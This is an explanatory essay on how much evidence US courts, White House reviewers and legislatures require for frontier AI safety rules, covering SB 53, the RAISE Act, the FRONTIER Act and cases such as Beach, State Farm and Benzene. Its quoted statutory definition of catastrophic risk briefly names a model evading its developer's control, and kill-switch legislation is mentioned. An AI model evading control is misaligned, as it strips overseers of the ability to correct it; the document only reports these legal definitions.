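# How much evidence an AI safety rule needs when it may deter investment

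## What has to be shown, and to whom?

Frontier AI regulation is the rules governments apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Lawmakers usually identify these companies by their revenue and the computing power they use in training. The rules mainly target catastrophic risk, which in AI statutes means the risk of a single event that causes more than a set number of deaths or amount of damage. Critics say the rules have a chilling effect on investment, meaning that investors hold money back, delay it or move it elsewhere because of a rule or because they expect one. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), President Donald Trump resists anything that could hinder the industry, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell compares the companies' pursuit of superintelligence,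 meaning AI that exceeds human-level intelligence, to Russian roulette.

The costs of a safety rule arrive early, and people can count some of them. Illinois will make large developers hire an outside auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). New York will charge developers for the running costs of the office that oversees them (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). Lost investment is harder to count, because nobody keeps accounts for a laboratory that was never built, but an economist can at least look for a fall in funding after a rule passes. The benefit is harder to show because it is the absence of a disaster. If ten years pass without one, we can't tell from that alone whether the rule prevented a disaster or whether none would have happened anyway.

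Economists assess rare events by their expected harm, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the loss it would cause. In an invented example, if an accident that would destroy $1 billion of property had a 1 in 100 chance of happening in any year, its expected harm would be $10 million a year. At 1 in 10,000, it would be $100,000. A rule that cost $5 million a year and removed the danger completely would be worth its cost at the higher probability but not at the lower one, and nobody has measured which is right. A cost-benefit analysis, which compares all of a rule's expected gains and losses, in money where possible, requires that probability. Break-even analysis instead calculates how likely the accident would have to be for the rule to repay its costs (here, 1 in 200 a year).

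### Burden, standard and evidence

People who argue over whether a rule has enough evidence behind it are often arguing about different things.

The side with the burden of proof has to supply the evidence, and loses if it can't. The burden matters most when evidence is scarce, because it decides the outcome if neither side can prove anything about a rare disaster or a cancelled data centre.

The standard of review is how closely a court checks a decision made by a legislature or agency. Under a lenient standard, the court defers to the legislature or agency, accepting a reasonable judgement even if the court might have decided differently. Under a strict standard, the judges examine the reasons and studies behind the decision. A poorly supported rule can survive lenient review, so surviving it does not show that the case for the rule is good.

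The quality of the evidence is a matter for scientists and economists as much as for judges. AP reports that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance that AI's future goes very badly at 1 in 4. This is an informed insider's judgement, as there is no series of past cases from which to calculate a rate, and its quality as evidence is the same wherever someone cites it. But a senator may vote for a bill because of it, while a government lawyer defending a restriction on speech would want much more evidence.

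### Statutes and agency rules

In the United States, the amount of evidence a rule needs depends heavily on who made it. A legislature has to show almost nothing for an ordinary economic statute. The clearest authority is the US Supreme Court's decision in *Federal Communications Commission et al. v. Beach Communications, Inc., et al* (1993), a dispute about rooftop satellite dishes. Congress had required cable television systems to get a franchise from local government, but exempted systems that served only commonly owned or managed buildings and used no public right-of-way. Operators who wired separately owned buildings together still needed a franchise, and four of them argued that the distinction was irrational and so denied them equal protection of the laws.

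The appeals court saw no reason for the distinction either. It told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency in charge, to supply "legislative facts" to justify it. The FCC replied that it knew of no considerations supporting the distinction beyond those one of the appeals judges had already suggested.

The Supreme Court still upheld the statute. It applied rational-basis review, the test for economic laws that infringe no fundamental right and do not classify people by traits such as race. Such a law stands if any reasonably conceivable set of facts could justify it, and the challenger has to rule out every possible justification, including those no legislator had in mind. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a legislative choice "may be based on rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". He suggested that commonly owned systems might be too small to be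 worth regulating. He also suggested that where buildings had separate owners, the first operator to install a dish on one of them could connect the neighbouring buildings so cheaply that no rival could compete. Thomas allowed that the assumptions behind both justifications might be wrong, but found it sufficient that they were arguable.

He defended this leniency by arguing that voters can correct a foolish law, and that courts would take away the legislature's independence if they made it prove its facts. Justice John Paul Stevens, who agreed with the outcome, objected that a test of conceivable facts is close to no review at all. A court that upholds a statute on this test has not found that the statute does any good.

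The Court was most lenient about where a legislature draws lines, and the AI statutes contain many such lines. A developer with $510 million in revenue would be very unlikely to win an equal-protection challenge to a $500 million threshold by pointing to a rival with $490 million.

Courts give agencies much less room than they give Congress. Under arbitrary-and-capricious review, US courts ask whether an agency considered the relevant factors and gave reasons that fit its record, the file of studies, comments and analysis before it. They judge the reasons the agency gave when it acted, so its lawyers cannot defend the rule later with new ones. The FCC's answer in *Beach* did no harm to an Act of Congress, but it would have been close to fatal for a rule the FCC had written itself.

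A reasoned record can still have large gaps. The law firm Severson & Werson summarises a later case, *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), in which the FCC had withdrawn a limit on television station ownership. The FCC had only fragmentary data on how the change would affect stations owned by women and minorities, and had received none when it asked the public for more. The Supreme Court accepted the FCC's prediction as reasonable on the evidence it had, and did not require it to run its own study.

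A single AI law can involve rule-making by both a legislature and an agency. The New York legislature wrote the main duties of its RAISE Act into the statute. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) explains that the act also lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services add reporting and publication requirements. If the office adds a requirement, it will need a kind of justification that the legislature did not need.

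Statutes lose the protection of *Beach* when they burden speech, and they face a separate test when they burden trade between the states. In speech cases, the burden of proof moves to the government. In *Time Warner Entertainment Co. v. Federal Communications Commission* (published by Cetient, an online source of court opinions), cable companies argued that the FCC's limits on their size violated their freedom of speech and that the agency had acted arbitrarily. The appeals court sent the limits back because the FCC had "not met its burden under the First Amendment" and had in part exceeded its statutory powers. The court also struck down some of the accompanying rules on which ownership interests counted towards the limits, because they lacked a rational justification.

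AI companies have begun to plead in the same way. In April 2026 xAI sued over Colorado's general AI statute on grounds of free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection, the National Law Review reports. Governor Jared Polis had signed the statute two years earlier but voiced reservations about its effect on innovation. Within weeks of the suit the parties agreed to halt enforcement, and in May Polis signed a narrower replacement. The original law was replaced without Colorado having to prove that it would prevent harm or xAI having to prove that it would deter development.

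### Who carries the burden in each forum

The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), in the White House, reviews significant federal rules and their cost-benefit analyses before they are published and before any court considers them. In the European Union, the central test is proportionality, which requires a measure to be suitable, necessary and not excessive for its aim. EU law also includes the precautionary principle, which lets authorities act against a serious risk before science has fully established it.

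| Forum | What comes before it | Who must show what |
|---|---|---|
| US courts, rational-basis review | Ordinary economic statutes | The challenger must rule out every conceivable justification |
| White House review (OIRA) | Significant federal agency rules, before publication | The agency must show that the benefits justify the costs, including those it cannot put in money |
| US courts, review of agencies | Agency rules, after publication | The challenger must show that the agency ignored a relevant factor or gave reasons that do not fit its record |
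| US courts, *Pike* balancing | State laws that burden interstate commerce without discriminating against it | The challenger must show that the burden clearly exceeds the local benefits |
| US courts, speech cases | Laws that restrict or compel speech | The government must justify the law, more or less strictly according to the kind of speech |
| EU courts | EU legislation | The challenger must show that the measure is manifestly inappropriate to its aim; the institutions must show that they weighed the relevant facts |

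In four of these six forums, the challenger carries the main burden. A developer who tells a court that a rule will deter investors will therefore usually have to prove it, and the rule stands if the evidence on investment is thin. At OIRA and in speech cases, thin evidence counts against the rule-maker instead, which gives companies that dislike a disclosure duty a reason to describe it as compelled speech.

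### The rules as they stand in December 2026

Five sets of rules and commitments matter most to frontier developers:

- California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.
- New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties with a 72-hour reporting deadline and penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.
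- Illinois' SB 315 takes effect on the same day with the same maximum penalties, and its yearly independent audits begin in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*.
- The EU AI Act has since August 2025 required providers of general-purpose models to document them, and providers of the most capable models also to assess and reduce systemic risks.
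- The White House accord of September 29, 2026 commits six companies to four layers of voluntary controls, from internal monitoring up to a board committee, as Mascellino reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

The four laws overlap a good deal. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) finds that the California, New York and EU rules all require developers to assess their risks and disclose how they manage them. Illinois adds outside verification. The accord also provides for outside evaluators, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it has no government-appointed auditor or single method of testing. The accord creates no legal duty, so companies don't need to challenge it in court and officials don't have to justify it there.

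No federal agency rule appears on the list, so for now OIRA has none of these measures to review. Congress has only proposals before it, including the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on incident reports and audits. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bill's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was reworking it in November and might advance it without her Republican co-author.

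SB 53 is the model for the other state laws, and its definitions shape the dispute. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that only about five to eight companies currently fall under the law.

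Catastrophic risk, in the same statute, is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or the use of that model, will materially contribute to one of two outcomes: the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or property damage and losses above $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
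- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that in a human would be murder, assault, extortion or theft;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

California's definition excludes risks from information that is already public in a substantially similar form, from lawful federal activity, and from the model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. New York uses the same definition, and neither state counts a fall in share value as property damage. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), in a version from before final passage, repeats the California wording almost exactly.

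The definition gives numbers for the size of the harm but not for its likelihood. "Foreseeable and material" could describe a chance of 1 in 50 or 1 in 50,000, and as the invented accident showed, that difference can decide whether a rule is worth its cost. The legislature's findings do not estimate the probability of a catastrophe or the cost of compliance. They record a concern that advanced systems could pose catastrophic risks, a judgement that some developers report too little, and a wish to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Under *Beach* the legislature did not need either estimate, but it may want both if a developer attacks the law's publication duties as compelled speech.

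## What must a US regulator show before it issues a rule?

If a federal agency had written the duties in SB 53, it would have been harder to leave out the probability of a catastrophe and the cost of compliance. Executive Order 12866, which President Bill Clinton signed in 1993, requires agencies to make a reasoned determination that a regulation's benefits "justify" its costs before adopting it. An earlier order, from President Ronald Reagan, had required benefits to "outweigh" costs, which suggests comparing two dollar totals. Clinton's wording lets an official conclude that a benefit is worth its cost even if nobody can put a dollar value on it. His order also states that some costs and benefits are hard to quantify. Companies have no right to sue under the order, so how strictly it is applied depends largely on the president's own staff.

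### From draft to publication

A significant federal rule normally goes through these steps:

1. The agency establishes a reason to act. The White House's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) accepts three: the law requires the rule, the agency needs it to interpret the law, or there is a "compelling public need", such as a failure of private markets to protect health and safety.
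2. The agency assesses the costs and benefits of the rule and of its alternatives, including no rule at all, using the best information it can reasonably get.
3. OIRA reviews the draft and its analysis, normally within 90 days, and collects the views of other departments. It can clear the draft, negotiate changes or send it back.
4. The agency publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and invites comments.
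5. The agency answers the comments, revises the rule and its analysis, sends both to OIRA again and publishes the final version. Opponents can then ask a court to check its reasoning.

Agencies must do the fullest analysis for "economically significant" rules. OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026) defines these as rules that have an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, or that materially harm such things as a sector of the economy, productivity, competition or jobs. OIRA can also review a rule outside this definition because it raises new legal or policy questions, as a frontier AI rule almost certainly would, but the agency can then submit a shorter assessment.

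The paperwork for a handful of AI developers is unlikely to cost $100 million a year, but a rule would still qualify as economically significant if it drove away investment on a large scale and so harmed a sector of the economy. OIRA therefore has to judge whether the rule would deter investment before anyone has analysed that effect properly.

### Which manual applies

Agencies follow the 2003 edition of Circular A-4, the White House's manual for regulatory analysis. The Biden administration issued a new edition in 2023, but the Office of Management and Budget rescinded it in February 2025 and reinstated the old one, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. President Trump also revoked Executive Order 14094, which had led to the 2023 edition. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, credits that order with opening the drafting of rules to wider public participation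 in *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review*.

The 2003 edition of Circular A-4 doesn't require a dollar figure for every benefit. An agency that can't quantify a benefit must describe it, explain why it can't be quantified, and judge how much it matters. If the missing number could change the result, the circular recommends a break-even analysis, which it calls a threshold calculation.

Under the circular, an agency should provide a formal quantitative analysis of uncertainty for any rule with annual effects of $1 billion or more. The agency presents a range of possible costs and benefits, with a probability for each, rather than a single best guess. It may use expert judgement where data are missing. An analysis of a frontier AI rule would rely heavily on such judgement and would have to show how much the experts disagree.

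The circular also sets discount rates, the yearly percentages by which analysts mark down future gains and losses to compare them with present ones. Under the 2003 edition, analysts should report results at both 3% and 7%, and may add a calculation at a lower rate when a rule affects future generations. The 2023 edition had lowered the rate to 2%, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4*.

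A $1 billion loss 30 years from now counts as about $552 million today at a 2% discount rate, $412 million at 3% and $131 million at 7%. A rule against distant harms therefore looks much weaker under the older edition. For a loss five years away, the figures are $906 million, $863 million and $713 million. The change of edition therefore matters much more to someone defending a climate rule than to someone who expects an AI catastrophe within a few years.

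### A cap on costs alone

A rule that passes the test of Executive Order 12866 must also satisfy Executive Order 14192, which Trump signed in January 2025. This order requires agencies to identify at least ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they propose a new one. It also caps the total cost that an agency's new rules may add in a year, after subtracting the savings from repeals. For the 2025 fiscal year, savings across the government had to be well above the cost of new rules.

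The cap counts a rule's costs but not its benefits. Suppose that a rule costs companies $50 million a year and prevents $500 million of expected harm. Its benefits easily justify its costs, but the agency still has to find $50 million of savings elsewhere. It would have to find the same savings for a rule that cost as much and prevented nothing. Better evidence about a rare disaster therefore doesn't change the savings the agency must find, but better evidence about compliance costs can raise or lower them.

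The order exempts rules that concern national security functions, and a government might well claim that exemption for a rule on AI-assisted weapons. The order also applies only as far as the law permits, so an agency must still issue a rule that Congress requires.

Trump's first administration had a similar cap, which required two repeals for each new rule, and its effect seems to have been modest. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported on five agencies in 2021. Three said they had not needed to postpone any planned rules, but the Coast Guard had given 13 projects lower priority, including rules on commercial fishing vessels. An agency with little to repeal, or little interest in AI, could easily give a frontier safety rule lower priority too.

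### The 2024 Commerce proposal

The federal government has come closest to regulating frontier AI with a rule that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed in September 2024. The rule would have required companies to report quarterly on advanced models and large computing clusters above set technical thresholds, and to answer the Bureau's follow-up questions within 30 days.

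The Bureau estimated a total burden of 5,000 hours a year and expected "between zero and 15 companies" to report. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, divided the hours among 15 companies to get 333 hours each. That is the lowest figure per company that the estimate allows. If only five companies reported, each would spend 1,000 hours. The Bureau did not convert the hours into dollars. If lawyers did all the work at $100.61 an hour, a wage that California's economists use, the whole industry would pay about $500,000 a year.

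Industry groups including the US Chamber of Commerce and TechNet replied that 5,000 hours was far too low. Rinehart also cites Peko Wan, who runs the cryptocurrency payments company Pundi X and put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company. Wan's business has little to do with frontier AI, so her figure is only an outsider's guess. Even at her upper figure, 15 companies would spend about $12 million a year in total, far below the $100 million threshold.

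Official burden estimates have a poor record, but the errors go in both directions. Rinehart reports that 76 of the 200 estimates the GAO reviewed in 2018 had no dollar figure. One understated the burden by as much as $270 million, and another overstated it by more than 12 million hours.

The benefits, according to the Bureau, were that the government would learn what the most capable models could do and how well their developers protected them, and could judge whether the defence industry could rely on them. The Bureau put no value on this knowledge and did not estimate how many accidents it might prevent. That choice is defensible, because a reporting rule prevents harm only if someone acts on the reports, and the Bureau could not know what it would find in them. But the proposal offered almost no evidence for either side of the main dispute. The number of hours spent filling in forms is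 very little help in predicting whether investors would leave, and a list of national security purposes does not show that the rule would make a disaster less likely.

It is unknown whether this would have satisfied OIRA at the final stage or a judge afterwards, because the Bureau never made the rule final. Trump revoked the Biden order behind the proposal in January 2025.

### California's investment estimate

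Executive Order 12866 requires agencies to consider effects on productivity, employment and competitiveness, but it does not mention investment by name. In California, by contrast, a state agency proposing a major regulation, one with an economic impact above $50 million in a year, must estimate the "increase or decrease of investment in the state". It must also estimate the effects on jobs, business creation and closure, competitiveness and incentives to innovate, and set out the benefits. The requirement applies to agencies, not the legislature, so SB 53 passed without such an assessment.

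The best-known recent example comes from the state's privacy agency, which wrote rules on cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and automated decisions. The rules deal with personal data and with software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or a school place, not with frontier safety. They affect tens of thousands of businesses, while SB 53 affects only a handful. They are relevant here because the agency had to answer the question that critics of SB 53 ask.

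Economists from Berkeley Economic Advising and Research and California State University prepared the assessment. Rinehart explains how they calculated the figures in its first version. For risk assessments, they asked people in the industry how long the work would take and settled on 120 hours per business in the first year. They averaged the wages of office staff, compliance officers and lawyers to get $56.40 an hour, for a first-year cost of $6,768 per business.

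They did not know how many businesses the rule would cover, so they calculated the cost if a quarter, half or all of the 52,326 businesses subject to the state's privacy law had to comply. The results were $89 million, $177 million and $354 million, and they used the average, $207 million, as their estimate.

For automated decisions, the economists assumed each business would need 240 to 360 hours of a programmer's time at $91.14 an hour, or $21,874 to $32,810. They based the hours on their own understanding of the rule and its similarity to the other two. They expected costs in later years to be 15% to 30% of the first year's.

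| Part of the rules | First-year cost | Yearly cost afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Updates to existing privacy rules | $369 million | No estimate |
| Cybersecurity audits | $2.0 billion | $308 million to $615 million |
| Risk assessments | $207 million | $31 million to $62 million |
| Automated decisions | $835 million | $125 million to $250 million |

The direct cost of compliance is about $3.4 billion in the first year. The economists then fed these costs into a model of the state's economy to project wider effects, including those on investment and jobs. If only a quarter of the businesses had to comply, the direct cost would be far lower and the projected loss of investment would shrink too. The model also leaves out founders who avoid the rules by starting their companies in another state, such as Texas, because its input is compliance spending.

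In 2025 the agency narrowed what the rules covered before adopting them, and its estimate of the first-year cost fell by more than half. The first estimate was for a draft that never took effect, so quoting it as the cost of California's rules overstates that cost. It was still useful because it gave the agency and its critics a figure to debate before the text was final.

Rinehart thinks the first estimate was too low. He objects to averaging the three scenarios because a rule meant for every business should have a headline cost that assumes every business complies. He also points out that small firms would have to hire outsiders, and cites a crowdsourced rate of $148 an hour for cybersecurity consultants. At that rate, a risk assessment would cost $17,760 instead of $6,768. Both points are reasonable, although a business that falls outside a provision has no reason to pay to comply with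 it.

His ten-year totals are less reliable. He values the official costs of the risk assessments at $4 billion to $7 billion in today's money, and those of the automated-decision rules at $18 billion to $28 billion. With his own inputs and 2% discount rate, the totals should be about $0.5 billion to $0.7 billion for the risk assessments and $1.8 billion to $2.9 billion for the automated-decision rules. He appears to have multiplied by ten by mistake, and the same error seems to affect his higher scenarios.

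Rinehart also asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours. For the Commerce proposal, ChatGPT estimated 280 hours in the first year, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140, compared with the official figure of 333. He calls his estimates "heroic" and offers the chatbots' answers as a rough check. The answers show that the hours are uncertain, but they don't measure any company's actual costs, and their fourfold spread gives no reason to prefer them to the official figure.

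### Would the review stop a frontier AI rule?

Judging by its record up to 2024, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) probably would not block a rule. It mostly negotiates with agencies and rarely blocks their rules. Susan Dudley, who once ran the office, reported in 2022 that agencies withdrew about 6% of rules during its review and that OIRA sent back fewer than 1%.

The analyses are often thin, too. Caroline Cecot and Robert Hahn (2020) examined 167 economically significant rules from 2015 to 2018 and found that only 37 quantified at least some of the costs and some of the benefits, so an AI rule with unquantified benefits would not be unusual. Agency staff often write the analysis after deciding what the rule will say, so it has little influence on the content.

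Political priorities also tend to outweigh analysis. OIRA has roughly 50 staff, most of them civil servants, and can only briefly delay a rule the president wants. Courts are lenient towards an agency that explains its reasons, as in *Prometheus*.

This argument has some serious weaknesses. OIRA can negotiate a rule down until it is useless without blocking it, and withdrawal rates would not show this. OIRA also has more influence over narrow technical rules with good data than over broad ones, and nobody yet knows which kind a frontier AI rule would be. An agency might drop a rule before OIRA sees it if its own economists thought the case was weak. Much of the evidence on how far analysis affects decisions comes from the impressions of a few officials and lawyers.

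OIRA's behaviour also changes with its leadership. In 2001, under President George W. Bush, it returned 14 rules to agencies with public letters explaining its objections, but it returned only four the next year.

Several conditions have changed since 2024, mostly to regulators' disadvantage. The Supreme Court has ended *Chevron* deference, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The cost cap has returned in a stricter form. The threshold for economically significant rules, which the Biden administration had raised to $200 million, is back at $100 million, so more rules need the full analysis. Executive Order 14215 has extended OIRA's review to independent agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission, many of which were previously exempt. *New OIRA Guidance Seeks Greater Public Participation in Review of Proposed Regulations* (Petersen, 2026) reports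 that OIRA also issued guidance in July 2026 meant to bring more of the public into its reviews. That could help safety groups as well as developers, though developers can usually afford more lobbyists.

The change of president matters more than any of these. The optimistic argument depended on a White House that wanted a frontier rule and would push it past the economists. That looks doubtful under Trump, and if a White House can get a poorly supported rule through OIRA, it can also hold back a well-supported one. The prediction that cost-benefit analysis would not block a rule may still be correct, but only because a lack of political will would stop the rule before it reached that stage.

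### What the FRONTIER Act would delegate

Congress can force an agency to act, and the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would do so. As introduced in July 2026, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to issue three sets of rules:

- minimum requirements for the safety frameworks that large developers must publish and follow;
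- licensing rules for independent verification organisations, the private bodies that would assess the largest developers;
- criteria for deciding when a change to a model or a framework is big enough to trigger further duties.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office calls this authority "narrow", and the bill itself sets most of the duties. But the first set of rules would determine how demanding a safety framework has to be, and most of the cost to developers could depend on that.

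The bill does not require the Under Secretary to weigh the costs of these rules against their benefits, only to follow the ordinary procedure of public notice and comment. The Under Secretary must consider the anticipated effect on developers only when raising the thresholds of computing power, revenue and spending that determine who is covered. Because the thresholds can only go up, considering this effect can only release developers from duties.

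Executive Order 12866 would partly fill the gap, because Commerce is an executive department and OIRA would review its significant rules. OIRA may take up to 90 days to review a proposed rule and up to 90 more to review the final one, which could use up the 180 days and leave the agency no time to draft the rules or read comments. The order allows a faster process when a statute sets a deadline, so the likely result is a hurried analysis of the most important federal AI rules yet written.

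The bill's cost-benefit test applies to AI models, not to regulations. A very large developer must reduce risk until the anticipated benefits of its model "outweigh" its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. The verification organisation, which the developer chooses and hires, would judge whether the developer has done enough.

This test could permit a lot of risk. A hypothetical model that brings society $50 billion of benefits a year and has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster would pass, because its expected harm is $10 billion a year. The test also makes private assessors, instead of government economists, responsible for estimating the probability of a disaster.

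The bill's heaviest power is the emergency order, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days, with a new finding required for each renewal. The Secretary would have to state the factual basis for a final order and, if the developer requested a hearing on the provisional order, would bear the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill does not specify how much evidence is adequate or require the Secretary to consider the cost of the suspension. OIRA would not ask about the cost either, because an order to one company is not a regulation under Executive Order 12866.

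The bill's sponsors address investment only by choosing which developers to cover. A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. The office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican author, says that tying coverage to such spending leaves smaller innovators free to build. That is plausible for start-ups, but a company near a threshold takes on new duties by investing more. The sponsors have not published an estimate of how companies would respond.

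LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors from both parties for the bill and, as of September, no action beyond referral to two committees. On November 19 Trahan published an outline of a revised version, but she had not released its full text by the end of November. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the revised version would let stricter state laws survive, whereas the July text would bar new state duties on the same subjects. Lau and colleagues report that the revised version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help to build their successors.

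If H.R. 9925 does not pass before the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. According to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, House Republicans still hope to meet that deadline with an AI bill from the summer. The bill described in the report includes a federal AI standards centre with $100 million a year. H.R. 9925 has no such centre, so the Republicans probably mean the broader June draft from which H.R. 9925 grew.

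A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would leave even less time for analysis. It would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to write rules requiring companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. The bill's Democratic sponsor, Rep. Ted Lieu, wants it passed before the current Congress ends, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

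## How closely do US courts check an agency's case when the harm is rare?

If an agency wrote AI rules in 90 or 180 days, it would probably have to defend them in court soon after, because companies and trade groups sue over most major federal rules. Agencies lose roughly 30% of these cases. Most disputes concern procedure or the agency's legal powers, and judges seldom examine a cost-benefit analysis in depth. When they do, an agency regulating against a harm nobody has seen yet is at a disadvantage, because it has no past incidents to count, while its opponents can document their costs.

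### The airbag case

US courts take their test of an agency's reasoning from the Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered carmakers to fit airbags or automatic seatbelts, and estimated that these could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. It expected 60% of new cars to have airbags. By 1981 the carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of them, mostly belts that a driver could detach permanently. NHTSA withdrew the rule, which would have cost about $1 billion, concluding that it could no longer predict much benefit.

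The Court held that the withdrawal was arbitrary and capricious. Justice Byron White wrote that an agency normally fails this test if it does any of the following:

- relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider;
- entirely fails to consider an important aspect of the problem;
- gives an explanation that runs counter to the evidence before it;
- reaches a result so implausible that neither expertise nor a difference of view can account for it.

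When NHTSA withdrew the rule in 1981, it still believed that airbags worked but did not consider requiring them in every car instead. All nine justices thought it should have considered that option.

The justices split 5–4 over the detachable belts. NHTSA's defenders argued that "substantial uncertainty" about a rule's benefits was enough to justify dropping it. The majority agreed that an agency may act, or decline to act, when the data don't settle a question. But the agency has to explain the evidence it does have, and should generally say why it is deciding before looking for more. NHTSA had not dealt with inertia. Once a driver reattaches an automatic belt, it protects them on every later trip until someone detaches it again. Justice William Rehnquist and three colleagues dissented on the detachable belts (Pierce 2026). He found NHTSA's explanation adequate, and thought an election was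 a reasonable basis for an agency to reweigh costs and benefits.

Courts apply the same test whether an agency issues a rule or repeals one. An administration that inherited a federal AI safety rule could not repeal it just by calling the danger speculative. A decision not to regulate would be easier to defend if no rule existed, because under *State Farm* an agency that has never acted has less to explain.

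### Proof that the danger is real

Several courts have demanded much more than a plausible explanation. The best-known example is the US Supreme Court's *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia at high doses, but OSHA had very little evidence about doses below the old limit. One study by Dow Chemical found three leukaemia deaths among 594 lightly exposed workers, when 0.2 would have been expected. Dow's researchers did not consider this proof, because the three had probably worked with other dangerous chemicals too.

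OSHA relied instead on a general policy for substances that cause cancer. The agency assumed that no dose was safe unless industry could prove otherwise, and set the lowest limit that companies could feasibly meet. It estimated that companies would have to spend $266 million on equipment and that the new limit would reduce exposure for 35,000 workers. An industry witness calculated that the limit would prevent at most two cancer deaths every six years.

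The Court struck the limit down. In the main opinion, Justice Stevens read the Occupational Safety and Health Act as requiring OSHA to find a "significant risk" before it issued a standard. Three other justices agreed. Justice Rehnquist cast the fifth vote on the separate ground that Congress had given OSHA too much legislative power.

In a part of the opinion that only two colleagues joined, Stevens wrote that OSHA had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not to exist. This is much easier than showing that the harm itself is more likely than not to occur. Stevens considered a 1 in a billion chance of death clearly insignificant, but thought a reasonable person might well act on a 1 in 1,000 chance. Under this test, an agency regulating AI would have to show that the chance of a catastrophe is probably high enough to worry about, but that chance could still be very small.

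Stevens also allowed OSHA to make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them, and said it didn't have to calculate an exact probability. But OSHA could not make industry prove safety without Congress's authorisation. Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, replied that the ruling placed the burden of medical uncertainty on the workers Congress had meant to protect.

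A later case dealt more directly with likelihood. The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a group of regulators that Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis, decided that severe distress at the insurer MetLife could threaten the financial system. The decision put MetLife under Federal Reserve supervision. FSOC had studied how much damage MetLife's failure might do, but not how likely MetLife was to fail.

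In *MetLife v. FSOC* (2016), Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington set aside FSOC's designation of MetLife. FSOC had promised in its guidance to assess a company's vulnerability to distress, then abandoned that promise without admitting it. Collyer also ruled that FSOC had to consider what the designation would cost MetLife, partly because heavy costs could weaken the company.

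Frontier AI regulators could make the same mistake, since it is much easier to describe a catastrophe than to estimate its probability. But the decision has limited force as precedent. Its ruling on likelihood rests on FSOC's guidance, which promised an assessment of likelihood, so an agency that had made no such promise could argue that the ruling doesn't apply to it. A district court's decision also doesn't bind other courts, and the government dropped its appeal in 2018 before the higher court ruled.

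### Proof about costs and alternatives

Asbestos was known to be dangerous, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) spent ten years on its rule and reviewed more than a hundred studies before banning almost all asbestos products in 1989. The EPA still lost in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), decided by the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

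The Toxic Substances Control Act required EPA to deal with unreasonable risks by the "least burdensome" means that gave adequate protection. EPA had compared a ban with no further action, but the judges held that it should have started with the mildest option, such as warning labels, and worked upwards, calculating the costs and benefits of each step. Because a ban was the harshest measure available, EPA had the heaviest burden in justifying it, especially for products with no substitute. EPA also had to consider deaths that the ban might cause. Opponents had produced credible evidence that asbestos-free brakes could lead to more road accidents and that some substitute materials themselves caused cancer.

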